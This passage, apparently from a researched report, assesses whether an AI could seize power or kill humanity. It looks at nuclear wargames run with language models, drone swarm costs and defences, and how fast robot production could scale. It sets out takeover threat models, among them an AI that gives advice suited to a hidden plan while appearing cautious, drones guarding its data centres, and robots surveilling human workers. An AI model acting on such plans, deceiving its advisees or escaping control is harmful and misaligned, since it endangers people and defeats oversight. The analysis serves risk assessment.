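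That record is reassuring, but it comes from a time when people did the intelligence analysis. If all sides relied on AI for it, their independent checks might share the same flaws. An AI might also give bad advice in a crisis without meaning to deceive anyone, and researchers have begun to test for this.

### What the wargames found

In the best-known early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues had five language models run eight invented nations for two simulated weeks (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, and some started arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. All five models are now long out of date.

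In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

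At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. A side reached that level three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be only a threat, the other de-escalated just 25% of the time.

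The rules explain some of this, because the side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that backed down was therefore likely to lose, and the game gave it little reason to avoid civilian deaths. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, and ran each version 30 times.

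In a scenario where the country was winning anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In another test of that scenario, Touchent gave the model the same English prompt and changed only the language it had to reason in. It launched 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese and 93% when told to reason in English, up from 40% in English without that instruction. Several other models launched almost every time in any language.

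Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran the largest of these experiments. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis, and the team varied the wording and the country that the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

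The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of the prompts it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who asked the same question could therefore get different recommendations.

### What simulated choices show about real crises

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of the 2026 experiments, and its results varied widely. It launched in every English run of Touchent's test but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. In Payne's games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time when there was no deadline and every time when there was one. An estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to start a nuclear war therefore means little unless it specifies the situation, the rules and the wording.

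These percentages don't predict what would happen in a real crisis. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) cautions that language models are not human decision-makers and that their behaviour reflects their training and instructions. A president has advisers, can ask for more time and may die in the war. The 2026 studies had no human players to compare with the models. According to Jensen and colleagues, an earlier study that did make this comparison found that the models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Its game was about a conflict between the United States and China and had no nuclear options.

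The experiments give a good reason not to rely on such models for advice in a nuclear crisis. Details that should not matter, such as the language of the analysis, can change a model's recommendation. A model that seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another, so a military could approve a model based on tests that missed its worst behaviour.

These experiments provide much less evidence about a takeover. The models were trying to win a game or answer a question, and none was secretly trying to start a war for its own ends. An AI with that aim would choose its advice to suit its plan, and might well appear cautious until the advice mattered. Its success would depend largely on whether the people it advised believed it, and the models in these experiments had nobody to persuade.

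## Could drones and drone swarms kill everyone?

The drones that exist at the end of 2026 could not kill everyone, and nobody is close to building enough of them to try. But Ukraine and Russia now make so many small attack drones that supply alone would not prevent an attack that killed a million people. Unlike nuclear weapons, drones can target individual people and leave power lines and chip factories standing, which would be an advantage to an AI that wanted to take over. Their main weakness is that a small drone that destroys itself usually kills at most one person, so an attacker needs more drones to kill more people.

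### The *Slaughterbots* film

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell released an eight-minute film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, an executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill their targets, and boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and students. Diplomats saw the film that month at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, and it soon had more than two million views online.

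Russell had been warning about this for years. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, he guessed that such weapons might eventually cost $10 each and attack in swarms of millions. His main concern was scale, because one person could launch a thousand autonomous drones, while aiming a thousand rifles takes a thousand people. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he explained that he worried much less about robot tanks because, at about $9 million each, they are an expensive way to kill civilians.

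In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the think tank CNAS, agreed that the technology existed but wrote that the film worked as propaganda and failed as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to: that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep the drones from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

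Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018, and *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints long extracts from their reply. As evidence that states would build such forces, they noted that the United States already had the Switchblade drone in mass production, and that in 2016 three American fighter jets had released 103 small unarmed drones that flew as a group. They wrote that production would "ramp up dramatically" once software replaced the pilots.

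Drone production did rise, but not for that reason. Ukraine made at least five times as many drones in 2025 as in 2023 to use against an invading army, and people still flew nearly all of them. Nobody is known to have built a drone force for killing civilians en masse. Three years after the film, a sceptic commenting on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that nobody was publicly developing such drones. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, thinks cheap killer swarms will become universally available, perhaps in five years and perhaps in fifteen. But he expects the great powers to gain little from them and weaker states to want them more, as a deterrent.

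Scharre's doubts about motive have held up so far, but they are only somewhat reassuring, because an army can attack civilians with ordinary drones. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had used human-operated short-range drones to attack civilians around Kherson, killing almost 150 people since the previous July.

The two sides disagreed less about terrorists than they seemed to. Scharre conceded that nobody can keep crude drone weapons from terrorists, just as nobody can keep cars from them. Russell and his colleagues thought that mass-produced drones would cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could probably buy millions, "if they were available on the black market". That condition has not been met. Homemade drones attacked Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, but by most accounts there were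 no more than a few dozen. Russell told Breaking Defense that the barrier was mass production, and that inspectors could detect a secret attempt at it.

So terrorists can make a few such weapons, but making millions takes an industry that a state runs or at least tolerates. An AI would face the same barrier, because autonomous weapons don't need pilots but the AI would still need someone's factories to build them.

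### How well do defences work?

Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that even chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. Russell and his colleagues replied by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that Britain had every reason to find a defence, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective.

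The Blitz is a weaker example than it looks. Almost nothing stopped the bombers, and they killed about 43,000 British civilians, which works out to roughly one per sortie. More people didn't die because most had shelter or lived where few bombs fell. Defences also improved, and by late August 1944 British guns and fighters were stopping most of the V-1 flying bombs, which were in effect early attack drones.

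Recent results are similarly mixed. Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, but that drones still cause about 80% of casualties in Ukraine. Defences against drones fall into five broad types.

- Jamming has been the most important defence in Ukraine, since one transmitter can affect many drones at once. It does little against drones that steer themselves or receive commands through a cable.
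- Guns and missiles shoot drones down. Missiles such as the Patriot are effective but cost far more than a Shahed, which is priced in the tens of thousands of dollars. In September 2025, NATO fighters had to use expensive missiles against cheap Russian drones over Poland. Guns cost less to fire but protect only a small area.
- Interceptor drones, such as Ukraine's Sting, are a bargain against a Shahed.
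- Nets and other barriers are cheap and simple. Ukraine has put them over long stretches of road, but people have to install them before an attack.
- Lasers and microwave weapons damage a drone or its electronics. The British government says that a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10, though that leaves out the price of the laser. The American company Epirus said in August 2025 that its microwave weapon had disabled 49 drones at once in a demonstration. Both kinds generally need a clear line of sight, and few are in service.

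Interceptors are much less cost-effective against small drones. A $2,500 Sting interceptor costs five times as much as a $500 attack drone. At the start of 2026, Ukraine was making about 1,500 interceptors a day, or about 550,000 a year, while Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones. That would be about one interceptor for every 13 attack drones. An army in this position has to rely mostly on jamming, nets and cover for protection.

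A defence that works for a base may not work for a city. Choussat argues that buildings block the view of sensors and weapons, and that nobody could protect every street. This seems right, and it means that Scharre's chicken wire would do little to protect civilians from a surprise attack. To cause extinction, however, the attack would have to succeed everywhere. Some people would be in submarines, on remote islands or in places that nobody thought to attack, and they would not need defences against drones to survive.

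### One drone for each person

*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a 2018 paper by Alexey Turchin, is the most direct attempt to work out whether drones could kill everyone. It starts with a deliberately simple model that ignores defences and motives. Turchin rounds the population up to 10 billion and assumes one drone per person, since a drone that destroys itself can't kill more than one. The cheapest small drones with a camera then cost about $30, so 10 billion of them would cost $300 billion. This leaves out delivery and losses, and a $30 drone was a toy rather than a weapon. Turchin considered $300 billion out of reach even for superpowers.

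He then estimated how far the price might fall. The largest military projects of the time, such as a new series of American nuclear submarines, cost over $100 billion, and he took that as the most a superpower would pay for such a weapon. That budget would allow $10 per drone. He thought this was achievable because the cheapest smartphones, which contain many of the same parts, sold for $20. Using a standard cost model, he estimated that making 1,000 times as many drones would cut the cost of each to a seventh. This works out at about 18% off for every doubling of output, and would bring the price down to about $1.30. At such prices, a superpower could afford tens of billions of small military drones, which he thought might be possible in the 2020s.

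Turchin did not think that a low price would be enough. He took the usual objections to the idea and turned them into conditions that would all have to hold:

- A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly with the help of larger carrier drones.
- They can get through defences and outnumber the people they attack.
- An arms race, a world war or widespread state collapse leads governments to build huge drone armies, which a deliberate order, a cyberattack or a mistaken command then turns on civilians.
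- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after small, cheap drones that can steer themselves.

He put the chance of extinction by drone swarm at about 1%. This figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and he gives no time period for it. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a wider collapse, for instance in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. He wrote that humanity could survive even if drones alone killed nine people in ten.

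The last condition, that no superintelligence has arrived yet, limits how far the 1% estimate applies to an AI takeover. Turchin discusses takeover separately. He says that an AI only somewhat smarter than people might lack the time to invent new weapons and would use existing military robots. He adds that once there was a large robot army, turning it on humanity would take very little intelligence, since the program would only have to find a person, kill them and repeat. The program would be short, but finding people would be nearly all of the difficulty. The drones would have to search forests, mountains and cellars, and something would have to keep them charged and repaired.

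### The same sum with 2026 figures

An updated version of Turchin's calculation would use a population of about 8.3 billion and the current price of a small attack drone, roughly $500. Ukraine aims to make 7 million drones in 2026 and Russia reportedly plans to make 7.3 million, for a total of 14.3 million a year, although both countries may fall short.

The table allows for losses in two ways. If 75% of drones never reach a target, each hit takes four drones. Alternatively, Ukraine's count of 2 million strikes and 320,000 Russian casualties gives about 6.25 strikes per casualty. The table's numbers are calculated from these figures and are not a forecast.

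| Case | Price per drone | Drones needed | Cost | Years of output at 14.3 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's model, 10 billion people, no losses | $30 | 10 billion | $300 billion | 700 |
| 2026, no losses | $500 | 8.3 billion | $4.2 trillion | 580 |
| 2026, three in four drones lost | $500 | 33 billion | $17 trillion | 2,300 |
| 2026, Ukraine's ratio of strikes to casualties | $500 | 52 billion | $26 trillion | 3,600 |

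The third case would cost about six times what the world spent on its armed forces in 2024. The times in the last column may be too short. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reported Vladimir Putin's claim that Russia made 1.5 million drones a year. If Russia made only that many, the times would be about two thirds longer.

The battlefield ratios are rough guides at best. Many of Ukraine's strikes hit vehicles and equipment, and soldiers are better protected than civilians, so an attack on civilians might need fewer drones per death. But the Ukrainian figure understates the drones needed per death because it includes the wounded and leaves out drones that never struck anything. Killing everyone would take centuries even if no drones were lost, which is an impossibly generous assumption for the attacker.

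The estimate of centuries holds only if output stays the same, and output has been growing quickly. If it grew by 75% a year, the rate Ukraine hopes for in its own output in 2026, it would pass 33 billion drones a year in about 14 years (arithmetic). But that growth would need buyers, and no army has enough targets to need billions of drones.

Turchin's expectations of cheap mass production have so far proved much too high. With three years of the decade left, armies get tens of millions of drones a year, rather than the tens of billions he expected, and pay about 50 times his price of $10. He relied on a projection that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, but *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports that about five million were sold in 2020. He was right, though, that jamming would push armies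 towards autonomous drones.

### Weight and distance

The drones would also have to be transported to their targets, but their weight would not be a serious obstacle for anyone who controls enough shipping. Turchin assumed that each drone would weigh about 100 grams, so a billion would weigh 100,000 tonnes and need large cargo ships. Today's attack drones are heavier. At an assumed 1 kilogram each, 33 billion would weigh 33 million tonnes, which is less than 0.3% of the about 12 billion tonnes of goods that the world's merchant ships carry each year.

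Distance is a much bigger problem. The small drones in Turchin's model could fly only 1 or 2 kilometres, and Choussat says that a loaded FPV drone usually stays up for about 15 minutes. If a drone could reach anyone within 10 kilometres of its launch site, each site would cover about 314 square kilometres. Covering the world's roughly 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica would take at least 430,000 sites, or more than 10 million if the drones could fly only 2 kilometres. Many sites would cover empty desert, but an attacker who meant to kill everyone would have to check the deserts too. At present people do nearly all the work of carrying, charging and launching drones, and few would knowingly do it for a plan to kill them.

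Longer-range drones exist, but they are expensive. A Shahed can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, which meets Turchin's condition on range. Even at $10,000 each, one for each of the world's 8.3 billion people would cost $83 trillion, about the same as the missiles needed to kill everyone. Turchin imagined small, cheap drones that could fly far on tiny engines, or solar-powered ones that would rest and recharge. He expected the solar ones to cover only about 10 kilometres a day, so they would take years to cross a continent and could not cross an ocean.

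### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

A weapon can kill huge numbers of people without coming close to causing extinction. The American analyst Zachary Kallenborn has argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could cause mass harm and no person would be in control to make sure they spared civilians. He discussed the idea with Russell in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). In a passage that Maas and colleagues quote, he says that swarms are unlikely to match most large nuclear weapons but could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

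Kallenborn was describing a future weapon. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, argued that such swarms were not yet ready for war. The swarms now used in combat are still small. Kallenborn's comparison also shows how far a weapon of mass destruction is from one that could kill everyone, since killing 8.3 billion people would take about 59,000 attacks as deadly as the Hiroshima bomb (arithmetic).

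Maas and colleagues used a threshold between the two. They defined a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years. Their chapter reports a calculation by Aguirre, one of the four who replied to Scharre. If each drone costs $100, half of the drones succeed and delivery doubles the cost, an attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. At $500 per drone and a success rate of one in four, the same calculation gives $400 million (arithmetic).

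For comparison, the chapter cites estimates of $18 million to $53 million for one North Korean nuclear warhead. It concludes that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but easier to get because they need no tightly controlled materials. It also considers arming each drone with a heavier weapon to kill more people. The supply of those weapons would then limit the attack, so the drones would no longer be what made it possible.

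Maas and colleagues judged that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, and they worried more about AI in connection with nuclear weapons. One of their reasons was that they expected production to be low. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Janes presumably had larger aircraft in mind, but the forecast was far too low as a guide to the number of armed drones. In 2025 Ukraine took less than five hours, on average, to make 2,000 drones. Turchin had made the opposite mistake and been far too optimistic about production.

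This changes the answer for a million deaths. At four drones per death, the attack would take 4 million drones and cost $2 billion. That is less than a third of the drones Ukraine and Russia together planned to make in 2026 (arithmetic), so limited production is now a much weaker objection at this scale. The chapter's other reasons still hold: delivery is difficult, a state that wants to threaten cities has other weapons, and a group without a state behind it would struggle to prepare such an attack unnoticed.

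The paper also mentions a case its authors think researchers have neglected, in which a government uses autonomous weapons for mass repression or genocide at home. This case deserves attention because a government that already controls the territory has no army to get past and can bring its drones as close to people as it likes. An AI that had taken over a country, as in Turchin's scenario, would be in the same position.

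Choussat suggests that a state might prefer drones to other weapons of mass destruction because a swarm could besiege a city without spreading beyond it, whereas a disease can spread back to whoever released it. This would make drones more usable as a threat but less suited to causing extinction. They don't multiply or spread from victim to victim, so each additional town needs its own supply of drones.

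### Which of the four tasks could drones do?

Drones would be most useful to an AI for protecting its own hardware. A data centre stays in one place and has electricity, so drones could recharge there and would not need to fly far. They could watch the surroundings, chase other drones and attack approaching vehicles. They could not stop a ballistic missile, and they would help little if people cut a power line or a gas pipeline a hundred kilometres away.

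Drones could also do much of the fighting needed to defeat armed forces. Choussat points out that Russia has lost a third of a fleet to a country with hardly any navy. But both sides in Ukraine have enormous numbers of drones, and neither army has collapsed after almost five years. Drones seem to have made it harder for either side to advance. An AI whose enemies had few drones might do better, though it would still have to deal with missile submarines at sea, which small drones can't find or reach.

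Drones are much less suited to reaching dispersed people. The war that Critch and Tsimerman describe involves fleets of tens of millions of drones. Even 100 million drones would each have to kill an average of 83 people to kill all 8.3 billion, so drones that destroy themselves could not account for the deaths. The drones would have to be reusable, or most people would have to die of something else, such as hunger.

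An AI would need far fewer drones if it used them only against the survivors of another catastrophe, as in *AI 2027*. If 1% of humanity were left, four drones for each of the 83 million survivors works out to about 330 million drones, or 23 years of present output. But the survivors would be harder to find, because they would be spread more thinly and would know that they had to hide. A launch site with a reach of 10 kilometres would have about 190 people within range on average, compared with some 19,000 today. Most of the workers who build the drones and their parts would also be dead, so the AI would need factories that could run without them.

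Drones could do little to run those factories. They can inspect a power line or carry a spare part, but people or robots on the ground still have to mine the ore, install the part and repair the machines.

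## What could ground robots add, and how fast could they be built?

Ground robots could do the physical work that people do now, and an AI that meant to outlive humanity would need that more than another weapon. In 2026 they can do only a little of this work. Ukraine sends wheeled and tracked robots to the front, mostly to deliver supplies. Factories have shipped tens of thousands of humanoid robots, mostly for research, shows and customer service. To replace the world's workers, robots would have to become far more capable, and perhaps 10,000 times as many would be needed.

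### What a robot on the ground can do

A small attack drone can fly only for minutes, but a ground robot uses little power when it stands still, so it can hold a position. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites Ukrainian officers who say that a single armed vehicle held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldier beside it. People steered it remotely, and it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

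Robots with legs can also work inside buildings, where drones have little room to fly and can't open heavy doors. An AI could use them to protect its hardware, because intruders who got past the drones outside a data centre would still face robots in the corridors. Ground robots could guard people too. The AI in Clymer's scenario keeps its recruited workers under constant surveillance, and a robot that can stand in a doorway all day suits that job better than a drone.

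The main thing ground robots could add is labour. Somebody has to replace the failed fans and power supplies in a data centre, repair the power station that feeds it, drive the trucks that bring spare parts and mine the metal for those parts. Factories have used robots for decades, and *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. But a factory arm usually stays in one spot and repeats the same movement on parts that arrive in the same position. Repair work is harder to automate because faults occur in different places, often behind a panel or up a ladder. Companies build humanoid robots partly because a machine with a human shape could in principle use the ladders, doors and tools that people already have.

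### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. Russian drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots carry food and ammunition forward and bring some of the wounded back.

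The ministry planned to field 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, more than double the 2025 total, according to the Greek news site Newsit. Dividing the number of October missions by that figure gives little more than one mission per robot. The count includes only successful missions, but many of the robots still probably arrived late or did not last long.

Robots have also done some fighting. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time in the war, and that the soldiers there had surrendered. Ukraine's Third Army Corps wanted robots to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* adds that the robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a trench or a building the way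 infantry can. According to Novyny.LIVE, an officer in one of the corps' robot units told a Ukrainian radio station that nobody can hold a position without infantry yet. If he is right, the 45-day mission was an exception.

Russian sources claim that 28 armed ground robots attacked near Lyman in late October, in the largest reported robot assault, and that Russian drones destroyed them. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reports that Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. If the Russian account is accurate, it suggests that a column of slow robots is an easy target for cheap drones.

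People steer most of these machines with a handheld controller while watching a video feed. In November a National Guard regiment reported that one of its robots had driven nearly 20 kilometres without an operator. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to make a three-dimensional model, so the robot was following a known road. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) calls this a world first, and Militarnyi made the same claim about a system the Achilles brigade tried. UA.News also reports that robots carry out no more than 0.3% of medical evacuations, so most wounded soldiers still depend on people to evacuate them.

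An AI could in principle replace the remote operators, but the mechanics would be harder to replace. Novyny.LIVE reports that military units modify every ground robot before sending it to the front. They add protection and stronger radio equipment by hand, which costs at least 35,000 hryvnias (more than $800), and then depend on spare parts and quick repairs in the field.

### Armed four-legged robots

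Four-legged robots are further along commercially than humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 81,000 of them in 2025, mainly for inspection, security and surveillance, and that the cheapest cost about $1,600.

The Chinese army has shown armed versions in several exercises. In March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV presented a new "robot wolf" that can cross rubble at up to 15 kilometres an hour. The robots share sensor data and automatically recognise and aim at targets, but a person authorises the attack. Brasil 247's *China apresenta "matilha robótica" armada com micromísseis em exercício militar urbano* relays a state media report that the system is already in mass production. In other drills, robots carrying rifles enter buildings ahead of soldiers, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Robopsi s puškami vpadnou do domu jako první*. In a live-fire exercise that China.com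 reported in November, soldiers controlled the robots' fire remotely.

The Chinese authorities chose to publish these demonstrations, so the footage and reports are weak evidence of how the robots would perform against an enemy who shot back. If the accounts are accurate, though, software already does everything except authorise the attack. Human authorisation is a rule about how the army uses the robot, and whoever controlled the software might be able to change it.

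Civilian models could also become weapons. Aktuálně.cz reports that robots from Unitree, a Chinese company that sells mainly to civilians, appeared in a 2024 military exercise, although its founder says the company does not work with the army. The American maker Boston Dynamics has promised not to arm its robots, but that does not physically stop a later owner from arming them.

### Humanoid robots

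Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 and more than 22,000, and also cites a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The market research company IDC counted about 25,000 worldwide and found that the average price had fallen from $37,000 to $29,600, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026).

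Even the lower estimates show very fast growth. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026. If the last quarter matches the third, these figures imply that the world will have made roughly 70,000 humanoids in two years.

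Few of the humanoid robots being shipped do the work that an AI would need. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of shipments to entertainment, performances, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing and warehouses account for 13% and 5%, which works out to about 4,000 robots in half a year. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, amusement parks and public transport. Vedomosti reports that one project that puts robots in Chinese pharmacies has moved from a trial to everyday use, but most factory projects are still experiments.

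Robots can be reliable at a single task. The American company Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 metal parts for welding. That record is respectable, but it comes from the manufacturer and covers one repeated job. A maintenance worker may do a dozen different jobs in a day, some for the first time.

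Robot makers usually claim two to five hours of work on one charge. Some models can change their own batteries, which makes the short battery life less of an obstacle. The Chinese company UBTECH has shown a humanoid changing its own battery in about three minutes. A factory could also buy two robots for each post and charge one while the other worked.

People can do some of a robot's work by remote control, and companies seldom publish how often a person steps in. A video of a robot folding shirts is therefore poor evidence of what it can do alone. When 1X began selling a household humanoid in 2025, it said its staff could steer the robot through chores it had not learned. Companies also use remote control to train the software. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text on the internet, but no comparable store of recorded hand movements exists, so companies pay people to guide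 robots through tasks and record what happens. The Chinese government has set up "robot schools" for this purpose, according to Yeniçağ.

### How well do general AI models control robots?

A robot's software has to control the motors many times a second, for balance and grip, and also decide what to do next. General AI models are better suited to deciding, while specialised models trained on recorded movements often handle the motors.

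*Butter-Bench* (2025), by the company Andon Labs, tested only decision-making. General models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner in an office to try to deliver butter to a person. They had to work out which package held the butter, notice that the person had moved and wait for them to take it. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, against 95% for people who steered the same robot, and clumsiness can't explain the difference because the robot needed no hands.

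Models did better at helping people program robots. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave a robot dog to two teams of employees with no robotics experience and let only one team use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, one more than the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. People were still in charge of the robot, and Claude mostly helped them connect to the robot's sensors and write code.

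Both results are more than a year old and probably out of date, because general models have improved so much since then. Better decisions alone would not be enough, because a robot also needs hands that can feel whether a screw has caught its thread. Denain and Rivière point out that software has often made up for simple hardware, and that robotics companies have done precise tasks with basic grippers. They still conclude that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work.

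### Robots that build robots

If the software becomes good enough, the main limit will be the number of robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that this number could grow extremely fast once robots can build robots.

Today a country that doubles its factories also needs about twice as many workers, and it takes some 20 years to raise a worker. If robots do the work, factories can build their own workers. Doubling the number of robots and factories then doubles how fast they can build more, so growth compounds as long as there are enough materials and energy. AI could also improve the designs, which would make each generation quicker to build than the last.

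Forethought expects this to happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by telling an untrained person through a headset how to install a machine, and physical output might rise tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and the whole system of robots and factories can initially copy itself about once a year. The last stage is manufacturing with atomic precision, which nobody has achieved.

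In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether the doubling time might eventually fall to a week and how far natural resources would limit growth. They think the case for this kind of feedback is stronger in physical industry than in software. That is plausible, because software research tends to get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, while a second robot factory is no harder to build than the first until some input runs short.

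A robot factory that buys its chips, motors and steel from companies with human workers cannot copy itself without people. To do that, robots would have to run every step, from the mine to the chip plant, and the slowest step would limit the speed of the whole process. No existing industry comes close to this. Even highly automated factories employ people to fix the machines.

### *AI 2027*'s million robots a month

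In the race ending of *AI 2027*, governments waive the usual rules in special zones in 2028, and the AIs convert existing factories there to make robots, which then help build better factories. At first, human workers do much of the construction, following instructions sent through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million new robots a month. *AI 2027* estimates that the zones would double in size about once a year if they were cut off from the rest of the economy, and that they grow faster than this because they can trade with it.

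The one-year estimate is based on car factories. According to the scenario, a car factory takes less than a year to produce cars that together weigh about as much as the factory itself, so a robot economy might copy itself in about the same time. The scenario also cites plants and insects, which can double in weeks, as a hint that much faster growth is physically possible. The car comparison is suggestive, but it favors a fast estimate because a car factory mostly assembles parts made by other companies, and its weight doesn't include those companies' factories, mines and power stations.

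Whether a million robots a month is remarkable also depends on the kind of robot. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, or nearly three million a month, most of them vacuum cleaners. A million humanoids a month would be more than 200 times the average monthly output in the first nine months of 2026 (arithmetic).

Denain and Rivière, of the research institute Epoch AI, asked how many humanoids the world could make if demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027. They judged that 1.5 to 3 million a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million was plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. *AI 2027* reaches 12 million robots a year much sooner, though they may not all be humanoids. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, since Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers run the expansion and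 mostly leave out robots that build robots.

### From 100,000 robots to a billion

A billion robots is a reasonable guess at what it would take to replace human labour, since about 3.6 billion people have jobs and a robot could work more than one shift a day. If the world starts with 100,000 capable robots, the stock would have to grow 10,000-fold to reach a billion, which takes log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings. The total stock of humanoids could reach 100,000 in 2027, though most of today's models would not qualify as capable.

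| Doubling time | Time from 100,000 robots to 1 billion |
|---|---|
| 1 year, roughly Forethought's and *AI 2027*'s starting point | 13.3 years |
| 6 months, the recent trend in humanoid production | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 week, the fastest case Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 13 weeks |

The time needed to build a given number of robots depends mostly on the doubling time and little on the starting number. Starting with a million robots instead of 100,000 would save only 3.3 doublings.

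The recent six-month trend is a poor guide to the future. Denain and Rivière call it anomalous, because growing quickly from a few hundred robots is easy and buyers mostly want them for research or publicity. IDC forecasts shipments of 750,000 humanoids in 2030. At that rate, making a billion would take more than 1,300 years (arithmetic).

### What could slow the growth

If the number of robots doubled each year until it reached a billion, the industry would have to make 500 million in the final year, so a part that is plentiful now could run short later.

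The scarcest parts today are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast but weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to humanoids. They think output could rise ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand surged, because a reducer is much easier to make than a chip. The last year of the example would need about 1,000 times the present output.

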